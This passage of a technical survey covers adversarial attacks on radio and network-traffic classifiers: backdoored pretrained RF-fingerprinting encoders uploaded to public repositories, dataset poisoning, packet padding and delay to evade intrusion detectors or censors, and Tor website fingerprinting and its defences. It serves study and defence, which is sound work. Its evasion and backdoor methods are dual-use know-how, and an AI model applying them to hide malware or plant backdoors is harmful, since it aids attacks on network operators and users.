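A defender who suspects a backdoor can try to remove it without finding the trigger. Fine-pruning deletes units that stay inactive on clean data, since a backdoor may depend on units that only the trigger activates, and then briefly trains the remaining network on clean data. Fine-pruning works less well if the trigger uses the same units as ordinary signals. Pruning can also reduce accuracy. *Protocol-agnostic and Data-free Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models in RF Fingerprinting* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) left it out of its tests for that reason, so how well its attack resists fine-pruning is unknown.

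A defender who knows the trigger has a better chance, though someone who downloads a finished model usually doesn't know it. *Wireless Backdoor Attack and Defense for Semantic Communications over Multiple Access Channel* (2026) studies a trigger-aware defence for learned systems that transmit the meaning or content of data. Training alternates between clean examples, poisoned examples and examples that teach the model to ignore the trigger. The defence greatly reduced the attack's success at every trigger strength and poisoning rate tested, without harming performance on clean data.

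### Who could supply poisoned data or models

Researchers and companies share radio datasets because good recordings are expensive to collect. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu warn that an attacker could plant triggers in such a dataset and affect every model trained on it. The altered recordings are hard to spot by eye because noise and channel effects make clean recordings irregular too. An attacker could also contribute altered recordings to a crowdsourced collection of spectrum data. If the organisers labelled the data themselves, Huang and colleagues' attack would require the attacker to supply a large part of one class.

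Outsourced training gives the attacker much more control, as in Tang and colleagues' scenario. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu also mention that, during hardware manufacturing, an attacker could alter the code on the chip that runs the classifier.

An attacker can plant a backdoor through a pretrained model without access to the victim's data. Zhao and colleagues study this attack on radio fingerprinting, the task of telling individual transmitters apart. The attacker downloads a clean encoder, retrains it with a backdoor and uploads it to a public repository as an improved version. An operator then downloads it and adds a classifier for its own devices.

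The attacker doesn't know those devices, so it targets outputs of the encoder instead of labels. The attack uses eight short noise patterns as triggers and assigns each trigger j a fixed list of output numbers, e_j. Retraining aims to keep the encoder's output the same on clean signals and make it produce e_j on signals with trigger j. Whatever classifier the operator adds will assign each of these lists to some device, usually the wrong one. The attacker spreads the lists far apart in the hope that different triggers will lead to different devices.

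The retraining used unlabelled recordings from other devices, a tenth of which contained triggers. Zhao and colleagues then tested nine encoders on five collections of Wi-Fi and LoRa signals (LoRa is a long-range, low-power radio standard). Between 73% and 99% of triggered signals got a wrong label. If all triggered signals were labelled as the same device, one would expect at most about 90% to be wrong in the collections with ten devices, because a tenth of the signals really come from that device. The same triggers reduced the accuracy of encoders without the backdoor by less than 6 percentage points, so the backdoor caused most of the errors.

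In most cases, accuracy on clean signals fell by less than 1 percentage point, and the largest drop was about 5 points. STRIP found only small differences in entropy. Further training on the operator's own clean data did not reliably remove the backdoor, even when it updated several layers. For one encoder, the attack's success rate dropped slightly once the operator had retrained 60% of the parameters. An operator who retrains that much loses part of the benefit of downloading a finished model.

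Zhao and colleagues inserted the triggers into stored recordings, so their experiments don't show whether the triggers would work after transmission. They also did not test the method on modulation classification. It may still apply there, because it depends only on the encoder's outputs, and an encoder for modulation produces the same kind of output.

An attacker might not need to upload a model. *A Comprehensive Survey of Wireless Foundation Models for AI-Native 6G Networks* warns that poisoned pretraining data could affect the shared representation and therefore every application built on it. Developers collect this data from many devices, sensors and networks, so an attacker could add recordings in many places. But the attacker would have much less control than in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, because the developer would choose the training objective and a few contributed recordings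 would make up only a tiny part of the data.

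## Why packets are hard to alter without changing what they carry

A radio attacker's signal becomes part of the classifier's input, but many traffic classifiers take numbers that software computes from the packets, such as their average size or the longest gap between them. An outsider can change those numbers only by sending different packets, which must still serve their original purpose.

### Three grades of unchanged content

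"Unchanged" can mean three things, and an altered flow can pass one of these tests and fail another.

In the narrowest sense, altered packets still carry the same thing if the receiving application gets the same payload bytes in the same order. *Amoeba* (2023), a paper on evading network censorship, uses a similar definition. An altered picture of a panda must still look like a panda, but altered traffic keeps its meaning as long as the original payload arrives and both ends interpret it identically.

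The second grade is a valid protocol exchange, in which the computers at both ends and the equipment between them must accept every packet. For example, the opening handshake has to run in the right order, and the lengths given in the headers have to match the data.

The third grade is that the traffic still serves the same function for the user. If every packet of a phone call arrives two seconds late, the exchange is valid and the bytes are the same, but the callers can hardly hold a conversation. *A Novel Perturb-ability Score to Mitigate Evasion Adversarial Attacks on Flow-Based ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2024) gives an example from intrusion detection, where a traffic classifier separates attacks from ordinary traffic. A denial-of-service attack overwhelms its victim with rapid traffic, so adding long delays between its packets may hide it from the detector but also make it harmless.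 The function can also stay the same when the bytes change, as when malware adds meaningless characters to its requests that its own server ignores.

### Feature space and problem space

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, distinguish the problem space, which contains real objects, from the feature space, which contains the numbers computed from them. If z is a flow and φ(z) is its list of features, a feature-space attack starts from x = φ(z) and looks for a change δ that makes the classifier mislabel x + δ. To use the result, the attacker needs a real flow z′ with φ(z′) = x + δ.

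A flow with the altered features may not exist. For example, no flow can have four packets, a mean packet size of 700 bytes and a total of 3,900 bytes, because four times 700 is 2,800. Even if a suitable flow exists, the attacker may not be able to work out how to build it from the features, since many different flows share the same count and mean. The gap between the classifier's input and what is sent is much smaller in radio, where Restuccia and colleagues could carry the gradient back through the channel to the transmitted samples.

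Pierazzi and colleagues set four conditions for an attack on real objects. They tested their attack on Android malware, but the conditions apply to traffic too. The first limits the attack to available transformations, the changes the attacker can make. An attacker may be able to add bytes to a packet but not remove any. The second is preserved semantics, which means the changed object passes automated tests of what it must still do. For traffic, the tests would cover whichever of the three grades the attacker needs.

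The third condition is plausibility, which means that a person who inspected the object would take it for a normal one. A flow can fail this test even if every packet is valid. *NetGuise* (Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2026) disguises one application's traffic as another's by changing packet sizes and timing. The paper notes that the opening messages of the encrypted connection may still identify the original application, so an inspector who compared them with the disguised traffic pattern would notice a contradiction.

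The fourth condition, robustness to preprocessing, is that the attack must survive any processing outside the model that could undo it. A firewall may drop malformed packets before they reach the classifier, and network queues alter carefully chosen delays. When Wu and colleagues replayed disguised flows through a test network, with timing errors of about 2 milliseconds, the success rate fell by about 3% for flows disguised mainly by delay and about 1.5% for those disguised mainly by padding.

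Meeting these conditions usually changes features that the attacker wanted to leave alone, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. If η is the unwanted change, the real flow has the features x + δ + η, and η can move the classifier's score in either direction.

### A worked example with four packets

A flow with packets of 600, 1,500, 1,500 and 300 bytes totals 3,900 bytes, with a mean packet size of 975 bytes. An attacker might find from the gradient that lowering the mean to 700 bytes would change the classifier's label.

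The sender can't shrink a packet without removing content, and padding would raise the mean. It can add dummy packets, which carry no content. One dummy isn't enough, because even an empty one would lower the mean only to 3,900/5 = 780. Two dummies of 100 bytes lower it to 4,100/6, or about 683. If the original packets leave 10 milliseconds apart and the dummies go into the middle of the first two gaps, the features change as follows:

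| Feature | Original flow | With two dummies |
|---|---|---|
| Mean size | 975 bytes | 683 bytes |
| Number of packets | 4 | 6 |
| Total volume | 3,900 bytes | 4,100 bytes (+5%) |
| Smallest packet | 300 bytes | 100 bytes |
| Median size | 1,050 bytes | 450 bytes |
| Standard deviation of size | 536 bytes | 601 bytes |
| Mean gap | 10 ms | 6 ms |

The sender wanted to change one feature and changed seven. Whether the attack still works depends on how the classifier weighs them. Suppose it computes the score

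(mean − 800)/100 + 1.5 · (number of packets − 5)

and flags the flow if the score is above zero. The original flow scores 1.75 − 1.5 = 0.25, so the classifier flags it. A mean of 700 with no other change would give −1 − 1.5 = −2.5, well below the threshold. The real flow with two dummies scores −1.17 + 1.5 = 0.33. The attack has made the classifier slightly surer that the flow is suspicious.

The sender could instead split each 1,500-byte packet into two packets of 750 bytes. Ignoring the extra headers, the mean falls to 650 bytes and the volume doesn't change. But the number of packets again rises to six, and the largest packet shrinks from 1,500 to 750 bytes. A classifier that takes the raw sequence of packet sizes doesn't use averages, but an inserted packet shifts every later packet by one position.

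elShehaby and Matrawy call these unwanted changes collateral damage. They also note that some combinations are impossible. A flow's duration, for example, can't increase while the gaps in both directions get shorter. An attacker who knows the model can look for packets whose combined effect is favourable, while one who doesn't know which features the model uses can't predict whether the side effects will help or hurt.

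### The limits on changing packets

Encryption usually protects data from being altered as well as from being read. TLS, the protocol that secures most web traffic, sends data in blocks called records, each with a check that depends on a secret key. If someone without the key changes a single bit, the check fails and the receiver ends the connection. Padding must therefore go in before encryption, or around the encrypted data in an outer layer that another computer later removes.

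A packet's checksum also depends on its contents but involves no secret, so anyone who changes the packet can recompute it. elShehaby and Matrawy tested their defences against an attack by Apruzzese and colleagues that adds a few random bytes to payloads, keeps each packet within its maximum length and recomputes the checksum. Sequence numbers take more work to correct, because TCP, the protocol that delivers data in order, uses them to count bytes. If a relay adds 100 bytes to one packet, it has to raise the sequence numbers of all later packets by 100 and lower the returning acknowledgements to match.

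Packets also have a maximum size, typically 1,500 bytes. Two of the packets in the worked example are already full and have no room for padding. Wu and colleagues build this limit into their method, which computes the padding for each packet as

u · min(M − s, B),

where M is the maximum size, s the packet's current size, B what remains of the total padding budget, and u a number between 0 and 1 that a neural network chooses. With M = 1,500 and B = 400, a 600-byte packet can grow by at most 400 bytes. An outer tunnel layer needs headers of its own, which lowers M.

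*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi, 2026) distinguishes a sender, which can schedule its own packets earlier or later, from a device on the path, which can only delay packets. Even a sender can't transmit data that doesn't exist yet, such as speech nobody has spoken.

Some disguises are easier than others for an attacker who can only add bytes and delay. Wu and colleagues disguised internet calls and the kind of traffic that controls malware. When their method was given the whole opening of a connection in advance, these flows passed as video streaming about 85% of the time and as chat about 79% of the time. Video packets are larger, so padding removed most of the difference. Chat required longer delays, and its sequence of incoming and outgoing packets was less like that of the original traffic.

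An attacker usually controls only the packets it sends. elShehaby and Matrawy consider it extremely difficult for a client to change the average size of a server's packets. A client can still influence the server's traffic indirectly, since requesting a larger file produces a larger reply. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) lets its simulated attacker alter packet-length statistics and bytes per second, but acknowledges that these depend partly on the victim's responses.

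In live traffic, the attacker must also send each packet without knowing the later ones. *Adversarial Network Traffic* (2020) points out that the content of a chat, email or call isn't available at the start, because the user hasn't written or said it yet. Its attacker therefore computes a universal perturbation from earlier flows of the same kind, as radio attackers do when they can't know the recording.

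Finally, dummy data must not reach the application. A web server would treat the extra bytes as part of the request and probably return an error. The receiver therefore needs software that recognises dummy data and discards it. Some protocols include this function. TLS 1.3, for instance, lets a sender pad a record, and every standard receiver removes the padding.

### Which limits apply to whom

The limits depend on the attacker's position. The table compares a sender, a relay that forwards other people's encrypted packets, and someone who contributes recorded connections to a training set:

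| Limit | Sender | Relay on the path | Contributor of training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity check | Can pad before encrypting | Can't alter the contents, only wrap them | Encrypts its own connections |
| Checksums and sequence numbers | Its own software sets them | Must correct them after a change | Its own software sets them |
| Maximum packet size | Applies | Applies, more tightly with an outer layer | Applies |
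| No data before it exists | Applies to real content | Can only delay | Can prepare content in advance |
| The other side's packets | Indirect influence | Can delay those that pass through it | Free if it runs both ends |
| Unknown future packets | Applies to live conversations | Applies | Can plan the whole connection |
| Dummy data | The far end must discard it | A second relay must remove it | Free if it runs both ends |

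An attacker who contributes traffic to the training data seems to have the most freedom, because no user needs its connections to do anything useful. But in *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (Severi, Boboila and colleagues, 2023), this attacker can't change or remove anyone else's traffic and has no control over the labels. The classifiers in the study use statistics of all connections within 30-second windows, including counts, sums, minima and maxima.

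Inserting connections moves these statistics in only one direction. If the largest connection in a window has 50,000 bytes, the attacker can raise the maximum by adding one of 80,000 bytes, but can't lower it. Counts and sums can only rise, and a minimum can only fall. The inserted records must also be consistent, with ports that match their protocols and packet lengths within the upper and lower bounds.

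An attacker who uploads a table of precomputed features instead of recorded packets avoids most of these limits, because no actual packets have to match the table. A defender could look for impossible records, such as one whose total volume differs from the number of packets times their mean size.

### Tor's fixed-size cells

In current versions of the protocol, each of Tor's fixed-size cells has 514 bytes, of which 509 are available for the body, according to the Tor Project. The other five identify the circuit (the user's path through the network) and the type of cell. If a message is too short to fill the body, the sender adds zeros, which the recipient must ignore under the Tor Project's *Cells (messages on channels)*. A few types of cell vary in length, including those that negotiate the protocol version and exchange certificates.

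TLS encrypts the cells and may put several in one record or split one between records, so an observer on the path doesn't see a series of 514-byte packets. However, messages of 40 and 400 bytes each fill one cell, so the observer can no longer tell them apart by size. The observer can still see direction, timing and larger differences in volume. A 20,000-byte image needs at least 40 cells, and a 200,000-byte image needs at least 393.

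Padding inside a cell doesn't affect a classifier that observes Tor traffic, so an attacker has to use delays and dummy cells. Tor provides two kinds of dummy. A PADDING cell travels only to the next computer, which recognises and discards it, but an outside observer can't tell it from real data. A DROP message can travel further along the circuit, and according to the Tor Project, the relays in between can't recognise it either.

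Relays can thus discard the dummy cells that a Tor client sends. But most of the data in web browsing flows toward the user, and only a relay can add dummies in that direction. Tor's system for this runs small padding programs at both the client and a relay. According to the Tor Project's *Circuit-level padding*, Tor currently uses it only to hide differences in how clients set up connections to onion services (sites that are reachable only through Tor), and only for up to the first ten relay cells. Adding dummy cells throughout a page download would require relays with additional padding programs.

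### What feature-space results can show

Many published attacks on traffic classifiers change only the features computed from traffic, not the packets themselves. elShehaby and Matrawy sort attacks into four levels of realism. At the lowest level, the attacker changes features freely. At the second, the attacker preserves the dependencies between features. At the third, the attacker changes real traffic and keeps the network connection working. At the fourth, the changed traffic also still serves the attacker's purpose.

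Recent papers often stop at the first or second level, and several say so. The five attacks in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) ignore dependencies between features, and the paper acknowledges that this can produce records that no real flow could have. *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (2025) ensures that no record is marked as both TCP and UDP, which are different transport protocols. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) rules out negative byte counts and fractional packets, and *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* enforces eight identities between features. Both say that a record that meets these rules may still have no matching packet sequence. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri et al., 2026) interprets its feature-space successes as a weakness of the model, not as evidence that an attacker could generate the traffic.

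*Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks* (2025) defends testing in feature space by arguing that it covers every attack with real packets, because all such attacks eventually change the features. Pierazzi and colleagues support part of this argument by proving that an attack on a real object can exist only if there is a feature-space attack that satisfies the same feature constraints. If no permitted change to the features can fool a classifier, it is therefore safe from attacks with real packets.

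This guarantee is hard to obtain in practice because a failed search for an attack doesn't prove that none exists. The test must also allow large changes. elShehaby and Matrawy note that a network attacker doesn't need to keep its feature changes small, because it only has to preserve what the traffic does. The study of network depth used the fast gradient method with strengths of at most 0.1, so a model that withstood that study's attacks could still fail against a flow with much more padding.

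A successful feature-space attack shows even less about real traffic. For success to carry over in every case, Pierazzi and colleagues require that the attacker be able to produce any permitted feature change with real objects. The four-packet flow doesn't meet this requirement. An attacker can avoid this problem by searching only among features it can control. If a classifier takes the raw list of packet sizes and times, padding and delay change those numbers directly, so the feature space is almost the same as the space of real traffic.

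### Attacks that produce real packets

Wu and colleagues measured how often several attack methods produce flows that break the rules for real traffic. Their rules allow only limited padding and delay, and forbid changes to the number, order or direction of packets. On average, 52.7% of the flows from an earlier method that uses precomputed changes were valid, compared with 78.5% for Amoeba. Some of Amoeba's failures may come from the stricter definition, because Amoeba is allowed to truncate packets under its own rules but not under these. Wu and colleagues' own method and a method based on a constraint solver always produced valid flows.

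Attacks that stay within the limits of real traffic can still succeed often. In *Robustifying ML-powered Network Classifiers with PANTS*, Jin and Apostolaki (2024) search for inputs that both fool a classifier and could occur as real traffic under various assumptions about the attacker. They report that research-grade classifiers were 70.33% vulnerable to the inputs they generated. In 2025, they reported that training on such inputs improved robustness by 52.7% without a loss of accuracy.

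Validity doesn't settle whether an attacker can produce the packets in time. Wu and colleagues ran their method first with the opening 30 packets known in advance and then with only past packets known. The table gives the share of flows that received the label the attacker wanted, or any wrong label:

| Traffic and goal | All 30 packets known | Only past packets known |
|---|---|---|
| VPN traffic, chosen label | 82.0% | 33.2% |
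| VPN traffic, any wrong label | 90.1% | 56.3% |
| Mobile traffic, chosen label | 81.8% | 5.6% |
| Mobile traffic, any wrong label | 89.7% | 41.9% |

The right-hand column averages over decisions after 5 to 30 packets, so the two columns aren't perfectly comparable. Still, not knowing future packets reduces the attacker's success far more than the rules on padding and delay, which were the same in both tests. On the mobile traffic, 5.6% is only slightly above the 3.2% that random padding and delay achieved in the 30-packet test. An attacker that only needs to avoid recognition does much better than one that must imitate a particular application.

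Wu and colleagues also replayed 200 disguised flows through a software network. The disguises were prepared with full knowledge of the opening packets. About 80% of the flows still received the chosen label, compared with 3.2% of the same flows without a disguise. The test shows that a network can carry the altered packets, but a replay sends stored packets and has no user at either end, so it gives little evidence about the third grade, whether the application would still work well.

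A small permitted change can also change the features a lot, which helps the attacker. Ennaji and colleagues exploit the fixed time windows in which many intrusion detectors count packets. If a window ends at 10 seconds, delaying a packet from 9.98 to 10.01 seconds moves it into the next window and changes the statistics of both. The payload, packet order and protocol exchange stay the same. The attack needs no queries to the detector, but it weakened detection only for flows with enough packets to redistribute. An attack that could query the detector succeeded more often.

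### The price of a cooperating far end

A tunnel removes several of these limits. In Wu and colleagues' setting, a program on the user's side wraps the traffic in an outer layer, and a relay beyond the censor unwraps it. Each end shapes the packets it sends, so the attacker can shape traffic in both directions. The padding lies outside the integrity check on the original data, and the relay discards the padding. Packets still can't exceed the maximum size or carry data that doesn't exist yet.

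A tunnel with enough spare capacity can work without information about future packets. Both ends can send packets of one size at fixed intervals, using dummy packets when there is no real data to send. The pattern available to a classifier is then the same whatever the user does, except for how long the tunnel stays open. Sending 1,500 bytes every 10 milliseconds takes 1.2 megabits per second in each direction. A user whose real traffic averages 0.1 megabits per second would fill about 8% of that, and any burst above the fixed rate would have to wait.

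A constant stream hides which website someone visits, but a censor could block it because it doesn't resemble ordinary browsing. Imitating a permitted application adds less overhead but is less reliable. Wu and colleagues limited the extra volume to 30% and the extra delay to 50%. Such overhead can also affect function. When their test link was already at full load, padding raised demand to 124% of capacity, and 1.84% of packets were lost.

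A defender can try removing the features that an attacker can easily change. elShehaby and Matrawy score how changeable each feature is from 0 to 1, using the geometric mean of five numbers, so a zero in any of them makes the score zero. For example, one number is zero if changing the feature would break the connection, and another is zero if the attacker has no access to the feature. They rated 18 of 47 features in one dataset and 31 of 88 in another as highly changeable. On the first dataset, a neural network using only features that scored zero had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms) of 0.954, compared with 0.956 with all features.

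Wu and colleagues found that a similar defence on application traffic made the classifier much worse at recognising undisguised traffic. Using only the direction of packets reduced the success rate of disguises from 82.4% to 2.74%, but it also lowered the F1 score on undisguised traffic from 97.2% to 41.5%. elShehaby and Matrawy's defence appeared to have almost no such drawback, possibly because their models kept information about the destination's port and region. In a public dataset, these may reveal which machines the researchers used for their attacks.

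Both defences also depend on what the attacker controls. elShehaby and Matrawy assume the attacker cannot change most features of the server's packets, but malware operators often run the server too. Wu and colleagues' attacker could not add packets, so it could not change the sequence of packet directions. A tunnel that sends dummy packets in both directions could change that sequence as well.

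## Evading classifiers of encrypted and Tor traffic

Classifiers of encrypted traffic have three main uses. Application classification assigns a flow to a program or a type of use, such as a call, a video stream or a chat. Network operators use it to set priorities, bill customers and enforce policies. Tor detection identifies connections that use Tor or another anti-censorship tool, so that a censor can block them. Website fingerprinting guesses which site a user is visiting from traffic that the observer already knows to be Tor.

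A Tor client sends its traffic through three relays, mostly run by volunteers. The first relay, the guard, has the user's address, and the last, the exit, has the destination, but neither has both. An internet provider on the link to the guard, or the guard's operator, therefore knows who the user is and can use website fingerprinting to infer the destination from the direction and timing of the cells.

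### Evasion for privacy and evasion to hide an attack

The operator of a radio classifier is usually the victim of evasion, but the operator of a traffic classifier may be spying on people or blocking their access to information. The person misleading the classifier may be an ordinary Tor user. Website fingerprinting researchers therefore reverse the usual terms, calling the classifier the attack and the perturbation the defence. For clarity, this section calls whoever runs the classifier the observer and whoever tries to mislead it the evader.

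Criminals can use the same techniques, as when a malware operator hides commands from an intrusion detector. *Blind Adversarial Network Perturbations* (Nasr, Bahramali and Houmansadr, 2020) shows how to mislead flow correlation systems, which match traffic entering Tor with traffic leaving it. A malicious internet provider can use flow correlation to expose Tor users, and investigators can use it to trace attackers who hide behind a chain of relays.

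An observer can retrain a classifier against a Tor defence sooner than a malware detector's operator can against a new evasion method. Tor's code is public, so the observer can run any defence built into it, record perturbed traffic with correct labels and retrain on that traffic. A malware author doesn't publish the perturbation, so the operator first has to catch examples of it. A test against a classifier that hasn't been retrained is therefore very weak evidence that a privacy tool works, but it may be a fairly good measure of how well new malware evades detection in its first weeks.

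### Closed worlds, open worlds and false alarms

The observer in a fingerprinting study has a list of monitored sites. In a closed-world test, users visit only sites on the list, and the classifier has to pick the right one. In an open-world test, users may visit any site, and the classifier must also recognise visits to unlisted sites. Deep Fingerprinting, a widely used fingerprinting classifier, is a convolutional network that uses only the direction of each packet. *Mockingbird* (Rahman, Imani and colleagues, 2019) reports its closed-world accuracy as about 98%.

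A closed-world test includes only visits to monitored sites, so its score can't count false alarms from visits to other sites. Suppose 100,000 page visits cross a network and 100 of them go to monitored sites. The classifier recognises 98% of the monitored visits and mistakes 2% of the others for monitored ones. It raises 98 correct alarms and 1,998 false ones, so fewer than 5% of its alarms are correct.

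Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang (2026), in *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World*, calculate this share as

precision = TPR / (TPR + WPR + r · FPR),

where r is the number of unmonitored visits for every monitored one. TPR is the share of monitored visits that get the correct label, also called recall. WPR is the share that get the label of a different monitored site, and FPR is the share of unmonitored visits that the classifier takes for monitored ones. The example gives 0.98 / (0.98 + 0 + 999 · 0.02), or 4.7%. For nine alarms in ten to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.01%.

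### Fingerprinting real Tor traffic

Most fingerprinting studies generate all their traffic with automated browsers. Shadbeh and colleagues instead operated a guard relay in Canada and recorded the direction and timing of real users' cells, without storing addresses. They used these users' page loads, whose destinations they did not know, as the unmonitored traffic. For the monitored traffic, they ran automated Tor Browsers in Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom, which loaded 103 pages from sites ranked just below the 10,000 most popular.

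Deep Fingerprinting, trained on monitored visits from Australia and tested on visits from Canada, recognised 92.2% of the monitored visits. With ten unmonitored visits for every monitored one, 95.6% of its alarms were right. The table compares five classifiers by their F1 score at that ratio, which here is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

| Classifier | Laboratory data | Australia to Canada | Both countries mixed | UK, six months after training |
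|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Fingerprinting | 0.945 | 0.939 | 0.973 | 0.685 |
| Tik-Tok | 0.921 | 0.872 | 0.964 | 0.653 |
| k-fingerprinting | 0.825 | 0.430 | 0.942 | 0.547 |
| Robust Fingerprinting | 0.964 | 0.046 | 0.974 | 0.754 |
| Holmes | 0.950 | 0.009 | 0.953 | 0.622 |

Robust Fingerprinting and Holmes, which depend heavily on timing, did very well on laboratory data but very badly when the test visits came from another continent, because they had learned the delays of one network along with the sites. Deep Fingerprinting ignores timing and performed only slightly worse. All five models became less accurate as the pages changed, but an observer can update a model with little effort. Deep Fingerprinting needed only about 70 visits per page, or about 7,200 page loads for the whole list, to recognise 90% of monitored visits at a false positive rate of 0.5%.

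The ratio of ten to one is too favourable to the observer. Since 10,000 sites are more popular than any on the list, each monitored page should receive at most one visit in 10,000, and all 103 together about one in 100, or at least 100 unmonitored visits for every monitored one. At 100 to one, Deep Fingerprinting's precision was about 80% when it recognised 90% of monitored visits, and this required 20,000 real background page loads in its training data. At 1,000 to one, the same error rates would give a precision of about 31%. An observer who already suspects a particular person of visiting a site has much better odds than one who searches everybody's traffic.

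The false alarms in this study come from real users' traffic, but recall was measured on automated visits that loaded one page at a time without interruption. Real visits to the monitored pages may be harder to recognise. Shadbeh and colleagues argue that Tor Browser keeps the difference between real and automated visits small, because it deletes cookies on exit and gives all users similar settings.

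Their result contradicts a 2022 study by Cherubin, Jansen and Troncoso, the first large test on real users' traffic, which found fingerprinting effective only for short lists of sites. Cherubin and colleagues trained their classifier on traffic at an exit relay, where the operator can see which domain a user visits but not which page, and tested it at a guard relay. Shadbeh and colleagues consider this setup unnecessarily weak, because an observer can visit the monitored pages and label the recordings. They can't tell which part of the setup hurt the classifier most. A later study by Jansen and colleagues corrected for the move from exit to guard and still got a median F1 score of only 0.35, which suggests that the coarse labels or the small number of examples for some sites lowered the accuracy. Shadbeh and colleagues' figures better indicate what a determined observer could do.

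### Perturbations computed from a complete trace

A Tor user could defend against fingerprinting with an evasion attack from image recognition. Rahman and colleagues adapted Carlini and Wagner's attack to recorded page loads, and it reduced Deep Fingerprinting's accuracy from 98% to 3%. When they then trained the classifier on perturbed recordings, its accuracy rose back to 97%. They argue that such attacks consistently follow the gradient of one network, so a retrained classifier can learn to recognize the perturbed traffic.

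Their own method, Mockingbird, is meant to be less predictable. It describes a page load as a list of bursts, which are runs of consecutive packets in the same direction. Bursts can grow by the addition of dummy packets, but they can't shrink. The method works as follows:

1. Draw a random set of recorded page loads from other sites, and choose the one closest to the user's own as the target.
2. Lengthen every burst that is shorter than the target's by a small amount, and leave the others alone.
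3. Run the result through a classifier that the evader has trained, called the detector. Stop once the label is wrong and the detector's confidence in the correct site has fallen below a chosen limit.
4. If the page load has almost stopped changing but still gets the correct label, draw a new target and continue from there.

Write b_i for the length of burst i, t_i for the target's and D for the distance between the two lists. The added amount is

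δ_i = α · (t_i − b_i) / D if t_i is larger than b_i, and 0 otherwise,

where α sets the size of the step. Suppose the user's bursts have 10, 60, 12 and 80 packets and the target's have 30, 50, 32 and 120. The differences are 20, −10, 20 and 40, so D is 50. With α = 5, the bursts grow to 12, 60, 14 and 84. The second burst stays at 60 although the target has only 50.

The detector only determines when to stop altering the traffic, and a randomly drawn target sets the direction of each step. The same page is therefore disguised differently each time, so a retrained classifier has less of a pattern to learn.

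Rahman and colleagues tested this on 95 sites with 518 page loads each. They trained the detector on half of the recordings and perturbed the other half. The observers trained two convolutional networks stronger than the detector, Deep Fingerprinting and Var-CNN, on perturbed page loads. For comparison, the table includes two earlier defences. WTF-PAD fills long gaps with bursts of dummy packets. Walkie-Talkie pads pairs of sites until their traffic looks the same, and makes the browser and server take turns sending.

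| Defence | Extra bandwidth | Correct site first | Correct site in first two guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 97–98% | Not given |
| WTF-PAD | 64% | 86–90% | 92–95% |
| Walkie-Talkie | 72% | 40–44% | 94–97% |
| Mockingbird, targets from monitored sites | 58% | 35–42% | 50–56% |
| Mockingbird, targets from other sites | 58% | 58–62% | 70–72% |

The measured protection from WTF-PAD depends heavily on the classifier and its training. An older nearest-neighbour classifier identified only 17% of the padded page loads, and Nasr and colleagues report 3% for Deep Fingerprinting at the same overhead of 64%. The 3% figure is probably so far below 86% because that classifier was not trained on padded traffic. Walkie-Talkie failed in a different way. The observer often can't tell which of the two paired sites the user visited, but knows almost for certain that it was one of them.

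Mockingbird held up better against retraining, but its protection is modest. An observer guessing at random among 95 sites would be right about 1% of the time, so being right 62% of the time is still a serious loss of privacy. Repeated visits weaken the protection further. When a user loaded the same page five times and the observer kept only the sites that were among the top ten guesses every time, only the correct site remained in 27% to 36% of cases.

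Padding also leaves some features informative. Rahman and colleagues measured how many bits of information each of some 3,000 features reveals about the site. The most informative feature revealed 3.4 bits without a defence and 1.9 bits with Mockingbird. Short sequences of packet directions were among the most informative features. In a list of 95 equally likely sites, 1.9 bits would narrow the choice to about 25, and an observer could combine features to narrow it further.

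Another weakness of Mockingbird is that it needs the whole sequence of bursts before the page loads. Rahman and colleagues suggest that Tor could maintain a database of recent page loads and distribute it to clients, but the database would become outdated as the sites change. The simulation also didn't produce reliable packet times, so the added delay and the accuracy of an observer who uses timing are both unknown.

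### Perturbations for live traffic

Nasr and colleagues prepare the perturbation before the traffic exists, so they don't need a complete trace. Like a universal perturbation in radio, it has to work on whatever traffic follows.

A small neural network, the generator G, turns a random number z into a list of scores, one for each position in the flow. The scores don't depend on the packets in the flow. The evader inserts dummy packets at the positions whose scores have the largest absolute values. A positive score means an outgoing dummy and a negative score an incoming one. Suppose a flow begins out, in, in, out, in, and the scores are 0.1, −0.9, 0.2, 0.7 and −0.3. With two dummies allowed, the evader inserts an incoming packet at position 2 and an outgoing one at position 4, and the flow becomes out, in, in, out, in, out, in.

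During training, the evader runs many recorded flows with inserted dummies through a copy of the observer's classifier and adjusts the generator to raise the average loss:

maximise over G the average of L(M(x, G(z))), taken over flows x and random numbers z,

where M is the operation that inserts the dummies and moves the later packets back. A packet's position is a whole number, so M has no gradient. Nasr and colleagues substitute an approximate one, which passes the classifier's gradient at each position back to the score for that position. After training, a new z gives a new pattern of dummies, so an observer can't simply memorise one.

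Deep Fingerprinting identified 92% of unperturbed page loads. Its accuracy on perturbed ones depended on the number of dummies and on the observer's reply:

| Dummy packets | Extra bandwidth | No retraining | Standard adversarial training | Training on this method's perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.4% | 60% | 84% | 84% |
| 100 | 2% | 28% | 48% | 60% |
| 500 | 11% | 8% | 19% | 24% |

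The bandwidth overhead is the number of dummy packets divided by the number of real packets that still fit in the classifier's 5,000-packet window. Nasr and colleagues report 0.04% for 20 dummies, but 20 out of 4,980 is 0.4%. A page that loads in fewer packets would have a proportionally higher overhead for the same number of dummies. Inserting packets adds no deliberate delay.

Retraining defeated the smallest perturbation and recovered much of the accuracy against the middle one, but had little effect on the largest. It also lengthened training by orders of magnitude. Nasr and colleagues conclude that their method beats Mockingbird because it caused a 91.8% error rate with 11% extra bandwidth. This comparison is unfair because Mockingbird was tested against an observer that had trained on perturbed traffic, while their method was tested against one that had not.

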